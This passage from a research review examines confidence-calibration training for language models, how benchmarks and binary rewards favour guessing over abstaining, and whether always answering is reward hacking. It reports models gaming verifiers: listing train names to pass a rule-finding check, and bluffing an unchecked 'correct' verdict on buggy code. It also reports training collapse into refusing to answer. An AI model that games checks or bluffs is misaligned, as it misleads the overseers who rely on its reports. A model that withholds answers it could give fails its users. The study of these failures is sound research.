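With α at 0, an honest model has c equal to p and the rate is 2p − 1, so when p is below 50% the model earns more reward by becoming less accurate. With α at 1, as in RLCR, the rate is never negative, but it is zero when c is zero. Any α above 1 keeps the rate positive for every value of c. Che and colleagues set α to 2 in their experiments. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% then adds 0.0575 points to an honest model's average reward, compared with 0.0075 under RLCR.

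*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on models that use tools, notes the same overlap between the lowest reward for a correct answer and the highest for a wrong one. It suggests that this can make learning sensitive to the training data, and proposes rewarding every correct answer with at least 1 and every wrong one with at most 0. A weight of 2 creates the same one-point margin.

### RLCR's results

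Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL term. They prompted the model to reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence. They trained one set of models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from each, and tested these models on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

Their main measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Accuracy in the table is in percent.

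| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Binary reward and a separate confidence model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly matched the binary reward's accuracy and removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA. On the other datasets, the binary reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error. RLCR also did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict whether the first model was right, which takes much more compute to run.

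The mathematics results were similar. After training on 15,000 BigMath problems, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the binary reward, but calibration error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward. On five datasets from other fields, calibration error was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with the binary reward. Brief fine-tuning on written uncertainty analyses before RLCR lowered the error on those datasets to 0.18, but also cut accuracy there from 50.9% to 43.8%.

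The reward accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis.

An average gap of 0.21 is still large for a developer who wants to set a threshold. On an unfamiliar subject, answers stated with 90% confidence might be right only 70% of the time. Damani and colleagues also found that the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

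Withholding low-confidence answers helps only if correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones, and low calibration error doesn't guarantee that. A model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence for every answer has no calibration error, but any threshold would keep all of its answers or none. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.50 for the ordinary RLVR model to 0.69. Using the average probability the ordinary model gave to its answer tokens as the confidence score did slightly better, at 0.72, but did worse than RLCR on the other datasets.

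### Confidence training on the questions that caused collapse

Che and colleagues tested their version on the same mixture of easy and hard questions that had made Qwen2.5 models stop answering. In their simulation, the model trained to abstain had stopped answering, but a model trained to report its confidence answered 44% of questions when it had a strong signal of which were easy, close to the ideal of 47%.

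The language models improved too. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared gap between confidence and outcome fell from 0.27 to 0.22. In one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage ended at 98%, accuracy at 94% and the squared gap at 0.05.

The smaller model's calibration was modest. Stating 69% confidence for every question would give a squared gap of about 0.21, assuming the reported accuracy and squared gap cover the same questions. Che and colleagues attribute the limit to how they read the model's confidence. They used a linear probe, which computes confidence as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations after it reads the question, instead of asking the model to write a number. Before training, the probe passed only 47% of questions that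 the model could answer more than 90% of the time.

Their explanation of why confidence training avoids collapse also assumes a continuous number of this kind. For a given answer, training pushes the reported confidence c in proportion to p − c, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so the push continues until the report is accurate. When they instead gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the reported values drifted toward the threshold, and results got worse or stayed the same. A developer who plans to use only one threshold should therefore still train confidence over the whole range.

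### Why written confidence clusters at a few values

RLCR models write their confidence as text, so training can reinforce a value only if the model sometimes writes it. Before reinforcement learning, models rarely write low values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high values.

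Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward a particular value is

π(u − m)

where π is the probability that the model states the value, u is the average reward for stating it and m is the average over all values. For the same difference in reward, a value that the model states 0.1% of the time gets a push one-hundredth as strong as a value it states 10% of the time. A similar shrinking factor kept collapsed models from answering again, so writing confidence as text brings back part of the problem that Che and colleagues' continuous report avoids.

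When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve during training. The trained model's accuracy differed by 39.1% between two mathematics benchmarks of different difficulty, while its average stated confidence differed by only 9.7%.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each question and sets the target confidence for each response halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own score, which is 100% if correct and 0% if wrong. If 60% of the attempts succeed, a correct response gets a target of 80% and a wrong one 30%. The training data includes equal numbers of responses for each target value, and the model learns the reasoning only from correct responses.

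With this preparation, RLCR's calibration error fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 31.2 to 18.2 on eight from other fields. Accuracy rose by nearly two points on both sets. The preparation also improved calibration error and AUROC for the four other confidence-training methods tested.

### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues prove that giving the most accurate answer with an honest confidence earns the highest reward. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the training updates for accuracy and calibration conflict. Both claims can be true, because the proof is about which policy is best and the conflict is in how training reaches it.

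Training a model to report its confidence can conflict with training it to answer correctly. Suppose, for example, that a group of eight responses has five correct answers with 90% confidence, one correct answer with 10% confidence and two wrong answers with 10% confidence. Under RLCR, the five correct answers earn 0.99 each, the other correct answer earns 0.19 and the wrong answers earn −0.01 each, for an average of 0.64. The correct answer with 10% confidence is below that average. Since GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, training makes that answer's correct reasoning less likely along with its poor confidence estimate.

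Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, gives the tokens of the reasoning and answer a correctness reward and the tokens of the confidence statement a separate calibration reward.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model to report its confidence lowers its accuracy. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a point on the kind of questions it trained on. On other datasets, it scored 2.3 points higher than the binary reward after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, RLCR scored 65.3%, slightly above the 64.2% for ordinary RLVR. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found a larger loss with Qwen3-8B. RLCR scored 68.2% in mathematics and 55.3% in programming, compared with 70.6% and 58.1% for ordinary GRPO and 72.2% and 57.6% for DCPO.

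### Withholding the least confident answers

Fan and colleagues also measured what the design is meant to deliver. They ranked each model's answers by confidence, kept the top half or the top 80%, and calculated conditional accuracy. Their own method, CREDO, doesn't sample a written number. It reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

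from the probabilities the model gives them. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly toward its target instead of waiting for the model to sample a better one. The table gives conditional accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Mathematics, 50% coverage | Mathematics, 80% coverage | Programming, 50% coverage | Programming, 80% coverage | Usable thresholds, mathematics / programming |
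|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 92.7 | 91.5 | 79.7 | 65.2 | 21 / 17 |
| RLCR | 95.2 | 91.0 | 80.9 | 60.8 | 15 / 12 |
| DCPO | 95.8 | 94.1 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 22 / 10 |
| CREDO | 98.6 | 96.2 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 372 / 932 |

RLCR was no better than ordinary GRPO at 80% coverage, even though its calibration error was lower in both subjects. Choosing a cutoff by coverage corrects for general overconfidence, so the result depends on the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks its answers. RLCR's lower accuracy canceled out its better ranking. Its calibration would still help a developer who needs to apply a stated confidence threshold without first testing how often the model exceeds it.

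Written confidence also limits which thresholds a developer can use. In programming, half of DCPO's answers had the same confidence value, the highest it gave, so a developer could not use a threshold to select fewer than half of them.

Sampling the number causes part of the weakness. When Fan and colleagues instead averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, ordinary GRPO's AUROC in mathematics rose from 0.78 to 0.86, close to RLCR's 0.85 under the same procedure. Even a model trained only for correctness still contained useful information about which answers were right. CREDO's lead comes from its training as well as this readout, because it gives more weight to answers whose outcome differs sharply from the stated confidence. Removing that weighting lowered accuracy in both subjects.

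### Commitment or correctness?

A more basic objection is that stated confidence may measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Think, answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The models were not told about this choice during the first stage.

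Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The probabilities that models gave to their answer tokens showed no reliable gap. If this also holds after confidence training, a confidence threshold would keep the answers a model tends to stand by, including wrong ones.

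Even if stated confidence were a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness, it would predict abstention better than correctness, because a model that abstains whenever its confidence is below some cutoff makes its choice perfectly predictable from that confidence. To rule this out, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probabilities could explain in the four non-reasoning models. The remainder still predicted whether a model would abstain, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

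Similarly, Gemma 4's internal activations predicted whether it would abstain better than whether its answer was correct. Right after the model answered, and before the prompt mentioned abstaining, a linear probe could predict whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. The best probe for correctness reached about 0.66.

The case is weaker for reasoning models, the kind that RLVR produces. Their uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token is a poor standard of comparison. In four of the seven reasoning-model cases where Kumaran had both measures, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did.

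Kumaran also tested existing models without training them on a calibration reward. He suggests that better training objectives might tie confidence more closely to correctness, and RLCR rewards that connection directly. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics tests, the AUROC for correctness was 0.64 before training, 0.78 after ordinary GRPO and 0.83 after RLCR. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics tests, the corresponding values were 0.72, 0.73 and 0.82.

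Those gains show that stated confidence can become a better guide to correctness, but it might still predict commitment better than correctness. Repeating Kumaran's two-stage test on a model before and after RLCR would show whether the gap closes. Che and colleagues acknowledge the objection and note that their design has not yet been tested with written confidence, since their probe bypassed it.

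## Do current benchmarks and leading models still favour guessing?

A developer who trains a model to abstain or report its confidence will still compare it with other models on benchmarks, and most popular benchmarks score "I don't know" as a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, has subtracted points for wrong answers since November 2025. Among leading models of late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4% of the test questions it failed to answer correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59%.

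### Benchmark scores as a second reward

Benchmarks influence a model in a similar way to a training reward, but more slowly. Developers try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score well. According to Kalai and colleagues, scores guide which data, architectures and algorithms developers choose and which models they deploy. A model can therefore end up guessing even if its own training reward doesn't favour guessing.

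In the MATH experiment, for example, a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors but lowered accuracy by about a point. A developer who compared the two versions by accuracy alone would choose the version without the penalty, even though it made more errors.

Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs AA-Omniscience, likewise argues that grading without a penalty rewards both models and the labs that train them for attempting every question. But companies also advertise figures other than accuracy. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 included a hallucination rate, at first 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then changed this and other scores. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

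### Ten popular benchmarks

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how four well-known leaderboards treat abstention. HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard combine existing benchmarks, while SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam rank models on their own questions. The four leaderboards cover ten benchmarks in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice exam questions | None |
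| GPQA | Multiple-choice science questions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 sets of reasoning tasks | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | None |
| IFEval | Writing that follows exact instructions | None intended |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 real software problems | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | None |
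| WildBench | Real conversations with users | A little |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. A language model grades each response from 1 to 10, giving 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" would probably get a 3 or 4, so a partly invented answer could score higher.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but that doesn't remove the incentive to guess. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gets every question wrong and gives 0% confidence in each answer has a perfect calibration score.

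The survey is small, and the researchers chose leaderboards for their influence, not at random. HELM contains hundreds of other tests, and some reward abstention. One question in a test of social bias, for example, describes two people of different religions running from a bombing and asks who planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell. But developers report the popular tests far more often. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results for the same three.

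### o4-mini and GPT-5 mini

The clearest published case of a model that guesses outscoring a cautious one comes from OpenAI. In their blog post, Kalai and colleagues compared the older o4-mini with a small version of GPT-5 on SimpleQA, using figures from the GPT-5 system card (the technical report accompanying the release). They later repeated the comparison for the *Nature* paper. The table gives both sets of results in percent.

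| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, system card | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, system card | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, later run | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, later run | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |

In both runs, o4-mini is more accurate than the other model but makes roughly three or more times as many errors. A very small penalty for each error would reverse the ranking. In the first run, o4-mini's accuracy is 2 percentage points higher and it makes 49 more errors per 100 questions, so the two models tie at a penalty of about 0.04 per error. In the second run, they tie at about 0.08.

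GPT-5 mini and o4-mini may differ in knowledge as well as caution. But GPT-5 mini was more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt told both to guess, which suggests that its lower accuracy without that instruction was due to caution.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that SimpleQA's grading already separates wrong answers from abstentions, and that its creators suggested a score that penalises errors. Developers often report plain accuracy anyway. A benchmark can therefore reward guessing when people quote only its accuracy, even if its grades could be used to penalise errors.

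### How AA-Omniscience scores a guess

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis built their benchmark around a penalty for wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the sciences. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy or ambiguous ones. Each question has a short, exact answer, and models must answer from memory, without search or other tools.

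One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader, another language model, would mark "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. The prompt tells models that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state a penalty or a confidence threshold.

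The main score, which Artificial Analysis first called the Omniscience Index and now calls the net score, is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

This is the ternary reward with a penalty of 1, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Partially correct answers score zero, like abstentions.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is

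wrong / (all questions − correct)

This rate differs from the error rate, which many papers also call the hallucination rate, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. In the earlier example, Model B had 45 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 40 abstentions. Its error rate is 15%, but its hallucination rate on this definition is 15 out of 55, or 27%. Model A answered every question, so its hallucination rate is 100%, and it would still be 100% with 99 right answers and one wrong.

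A model with little knowledge can also easily achieve a low rate. In early September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. The rate is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

At launch, the penalty changed the rankings considerably. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% gave it a score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, scored higher, at about −6, despite an accuracy of only 16%, because its hallucination rate was 26%.

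A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth of 36. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a future version could subtract only half a point per error. No model came close to declining every question, since the one that declined most often still attempted 42% of them.

A model could also offer several guesses without risking a penalty if it first said it didn't know the answer. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, including the right one. The grader must mark this response as not attempted. *KARL* reports a similar hedge during training.

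### Leading models in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions with a set of 3,000, called version 1.1. Removing questions that had become too easy lowered most models' scores. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard gives net scores of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the remaining figures in the table are approximate values calculated from the formulas.

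| | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained or partly correct, % | Hallucination rate, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 50 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69 | 46 |

Ranking the three models by net score reverses their order by accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 answers about nine more questions per hundred correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but gets about 17 more wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore has the best score of the three at any penalty above roughly half a point per error. More than 90% of the answers it gives are correct, so it would score above zero even at a penalty of 9 points, while the other two would fall far below. None of the four models in the SimpleQA study of early 2026 got more than 90% of its given answers right, though that study used different questions.

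Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, 4%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra still placed second in the company's overall ranking despite guessing often. Gemini 4 Carbon had led the same ranking in late October with a much lower hallucination rate, so a model can rank highly whether or not it guesses often.

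Changes over time also differ between developers. On the original questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus at launch to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Part of the rise came from better knowledge. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and about 31% wrong, a hallucination rate of 49%. On the same questions, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and about 24% wrong, a hallucination rate of about 73%. The newer model makes fewer errors because it misses far fewer questions, but it guesses on a larger share of those it misses. The questions it misses may be harder on average, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

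OpenAI's and Google's models changed more in their willingness to abstain. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while accuracy rose only modestly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the model's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 51% because the questions changed between the two measurements.

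### Guessing in an overall ranking

A separate hallucination test matters less if the headline ranking ignores it. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue for changing the main benchmarks instead of adding specialized ones. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations, is a partial example of such a change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the weight in version 5.0.1, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The points a model can earn from this part are

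10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

This formula discourages guessing more than its double weight on accuracy may suggest. A model that never answers earns 5 points, while a model that always answers has a hallucination rate of 100% and earns 10 times its accuracy. Always answering therefore scores higher than never answering only if the model gets more than half of the questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon earns about 10.3 points, Claude Opus 5.5 about 9.0 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 8.4. Given Claude Opus 5.5's results, answering one more question would raise its total only if the chance of being right were above about 84%.

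The rest of the index is more like the benchmarks in the 2025 survey. Seven other evaluations, with 70% of the weight, give a declined task no more credit than a failed one. Most of them are pass/fail tests of coding, science or work with documents. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, collects a confidence score with each answer, but only correctness counts toward the index. The remaining evaluation, AA-Briefcase, simulates long office projects. Agents can abandon an impossible task, but the instructions for this option include "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

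How much this matters depends on the task. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails, while a false legal citation or a mistaken figure in a report is harder to notice. The company also has a test for legal work, outside the index, that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

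### What the rates can and cannot reveal about training

A hallucination rate describes a model's behavior under one prompt, at one level of reasoning effort and on one kind of question, but it doesn't identify the cause of that behavior. A low rate could come from an error penalty, fine-tuning on refusals, confidence training or a filter outside the model, while a high rate could come from a binary reward or from the model's poor ability to judge whether its answers are correct. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate fell by a large amount with little gain in accuracy, which suggests that something other than its knowledge changed, but the drop doesn't show what that was.

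Abstention also depends on the prompt. The AA-Omniscience prompt says that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, and in Moon's experiment abstention ranged from 4% to 91% depending on the prompt's wording. The same models might therefore guess much more or much less in ordinary use. AA-Omniscience also covers only short factual questions, whereas AbstentionBench found reduced abstention on mathematics problems with missing information.

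Developers' documents are clearer about goals and measurements than about rewards. OpenAI's guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and its blog post describes abstaining as part of humility, one of the company's core values. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which they consider arguably better than plain accuracy.

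Both companies therefore count errors against a model's score in at least some tests. That makes it more likely that they select models partly for caution, but a company can report a net score without using it as a training reward. It is not known whether GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon differ because they had different rewards for abstention or for some other reason.

### Do users prefer a model that answers?

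Commercial pressure may also encourage guessing. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in a 2025 essay for *The Conversation* that OpenAI's proposed remedy would drive away its customers. Xing suggested that users accustomed to confident answers would soon leave if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to even 30% of questions. Xing also argued that estimating confidence takes more computation than simply answering, and that cheaper chips wouldn't remove this relative disadvantage. On this view, new benchmarks would change little because business incentives would still favour guessing.

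The argument about extra computation applies much more to some methods than to others. The consistency check in the SimpleQA study needs two answers and a judgment for each question, which roughly triples the number of model calls. A model trained with an error penalty can abstain within a single response, and in the logic-puzzle experiment abstaining often let it stop reasoning early. Methods such as RLCR add a short confidence statement, which can follow a longer analysis. For these trained models, most of the extra computation happens during training rather than on every query.

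Kalai and colleagues also reply that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. In their example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be in its answer.

The argument about users is harder to dismiss, but its 30% figure is hypothetical. The share of questions a model declines depends on their difficulty and on the confidence threshold. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 36% of the questions in AA-Omniscience, which the benchmark's creators chose for their difficulty. Everyday questions are probably easier. On competition mathematics, the model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained on 6% of problems. A developer worried about losing users could set a low threshold, which would remove the least reliable guesses and keep most answers.

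Users can also still get a guess from a model that abstains by default, since GPT-5 mini almost always answered when told to. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so the developer has to choose a default. If Xing is right, competition will push this default toward answering.

Google's low-rate models are evidence against the claim that no major developer would choose a cautious default. They don't show that users like that default, because people choose a model for many reasons besides how often it abstains. Researchers could test this directly by giving similar users two versions of the same model with different thresholds for abstaining and comparing how many return, separately for casual questions and for work where errors have serious consequences.

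## Is always answering reward hacking, and where else does a default behaviour collect the reward?

A binary reward gives credit only for correct answers. A model that always answers maximizes that credit without exploiting errors in the checker, so whether it is hacking the reward depends on what the developer meant the reward to measure.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The proxy is the reward used in training, and the true reward measures what the developer wants. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

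J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. In one example, a robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. The robot then gets more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

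A binary reward fits this definition if errors do harm. In the 100-question example, answering only when the chance of being right is at least 50% scores 67 under a binary reward, and answering everything scores 69. If each error should lose 3 points, the true scores are 28 and −24. Answering any question with a chance of success above zero but below the confidence threshold raises average accuracy and lowers the average true score.

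However, almost every proxy fits the definition. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can be any random mixture of actions, two rewards are unhackable only when one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result and corrects a companion theorem, under which less trivial exceptions usually exist for a finite set of policies. For policies that differ only in how often they answer each question, a binary reward and a penalized one give the same ranking only if the model has the same chance of success on every question and that chance is above the threshold, which isn't true of real question sets.

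A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, demands less of a proxy. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy, such as the untrained model. The proxy is hackable if its best policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The TruthRL results allow a rough test, with the trained models standing in for the best policy. If each error costs 1 point, the average scores per 100 questions are:

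| | Before training | After binary-reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no retrieval | −38.7 | −42.0 |
| Llama, no retrieval | −21.0 | −26.6 |
| Qwen, retrieval | −7.9 | −2.2 |
| Llama, retrieval | −16.4 | +4.5 |

By this standard, training led to reward hacking when the models answered from memory but not when they had retrieved documents. The result also depends on the penalty for an error. Qwen with retrieval would score lower after training than before if the penalty were more than about 2.6 points per error.

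### A misleading proxy or a faulty specification?

Always answering is arguably reward hacking because accuracy is only a proxy for usefulness, and guessing raises accuracy while making the answers less reliable. Some developers, including OpenAI in its guidelines, have written down a true reward that differs from accuracy.

The argument against calling always answering reward hacking is that the model does exactly what the reward specifies. Moya and colleagues apply Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to RLVR, with correctness as the true reward. If the checker is exact, the proxy reward is identical to the true reward, so there is nothing to hack. On this view, the developer is at fault for not including a penalty for errors.

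These positions conflict less than they seem to. The formal definition describes a pair of rewards and doesn't assign blame, so a reward can be hackable because it was badly specified. The remaining disagreement is about what the true reward is. If failed attempts do little harm, as in much coding, correctness may be all that matters, and always attempting the task is then not a hack. But errors also matter when nobody will catch them. The claim that the model only did what was asked is also weaker if the prompt invited it to abstain, as in the TruthRL tests.

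The distinction affects the remedy. A developer can fix a checker that accepts wrong answers, but making the checker stricter won't stop a model from guessing, because the existing checker already marks wrong guesses as wrong. To change the incentive to guess, the developer has to score errors differently from abstentions.

### No exploit to discover

Most exploits have to appear in a model's responses before training can reinforce them. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, observed this in a task about trains. The model sees facts about each train, including whether it is eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker tests only whether the response gives each of these trains the right label, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

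To detect this shortcut, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. For the copy trained with the ordinary check, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. The copy trained with the renamed check showed almost no gap.

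Longer training and more reasoning also made the shortcut more common in existing models. OLMo 3 32B never used it in 1,000 tasks, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR training, used it in 13. GPT-5-mini never used it at low reasoning effort, but used it in 32 tasks at medium and more than 80 at high.

A model needs no such discovery to always answer. The untrained models in the TruthRL experiment already answered 84% to 92% of the questions, so training could reinforce the behavior from the first step. The output also looks like ordinary work, because a wrong birthday has the same form as a right one, whereas a list of train names is visibly not a rule.

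In one respect, always answering is easier to detect than a checker's mistakes. Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot tell from the training record alone whether a checker accepts wrong answers, because the record would look the same if those answers were right. Wrong guesses are already marked as wrong, so the developer only has to count them separately from abstentions.

The line between a default and an exploit isn't sharp. Moya and colleagues also cite evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model learned during earlier fine-tuning. Like a default, such a hack is present before reinforcement learning begins, although the developer may not know about it.

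### A verdict that earns its reward unchecked

The logic experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov stood in for a similar problem in code review, where a model reads a Python function and labels it correct or buggy. If the label is "buggy", the model must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this by running the function. Tests cannot confirm "correct", because a function can pass them all and still have a bug.

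Answering "correct" earns 0.3 without any check, while answering "buggy" earns r with a valid counterexample and 0 without one. In one example, the function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n equal to 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input is a valid counterexample. Calling the function correct would be a bluff but would still earn 0.3. Bottman and Oblomkov had hidden tests that could catch these bugs, but left those tests out of the reward so that each buggy function would represent one that real tests miss.

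Let b be the reward for the unchecked verdict and p the chance that an attempted counterexample is valid. A bluff earns b for certain, while an attempt earns pr on average. In a group of n responses to a buggy function, of which k are bluffs, the average advantages without division by the standard deviation are

bluff: (n − k)(b − pr)/n

attempt: k(pr − b)/n

Training on any mixed group therefore favors attempts on average when pr/b is above 1 and bluffs when it is below 1. One of the code models started with p at 0.735, so a valid counterexample had to earn at least 0.41 to match the guaranteed 0.3 for a bluff.

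The researchers tested this prediction in seven conditions, measuring p before training. They counted a run as collapsed if the final model gave the honest response on at most 20% of the relevant items (the buggy functions, in the code task), and as surviving if it did so on at least 60%. The table shows the closest ratios on either side at which all runs had the same outcome.

| Task | p before training | Ratio at which all collapsed | Ratio at which all survived |
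|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Same, after preparatory training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, after preparatory training | 0.77 | None found | 1.07 |
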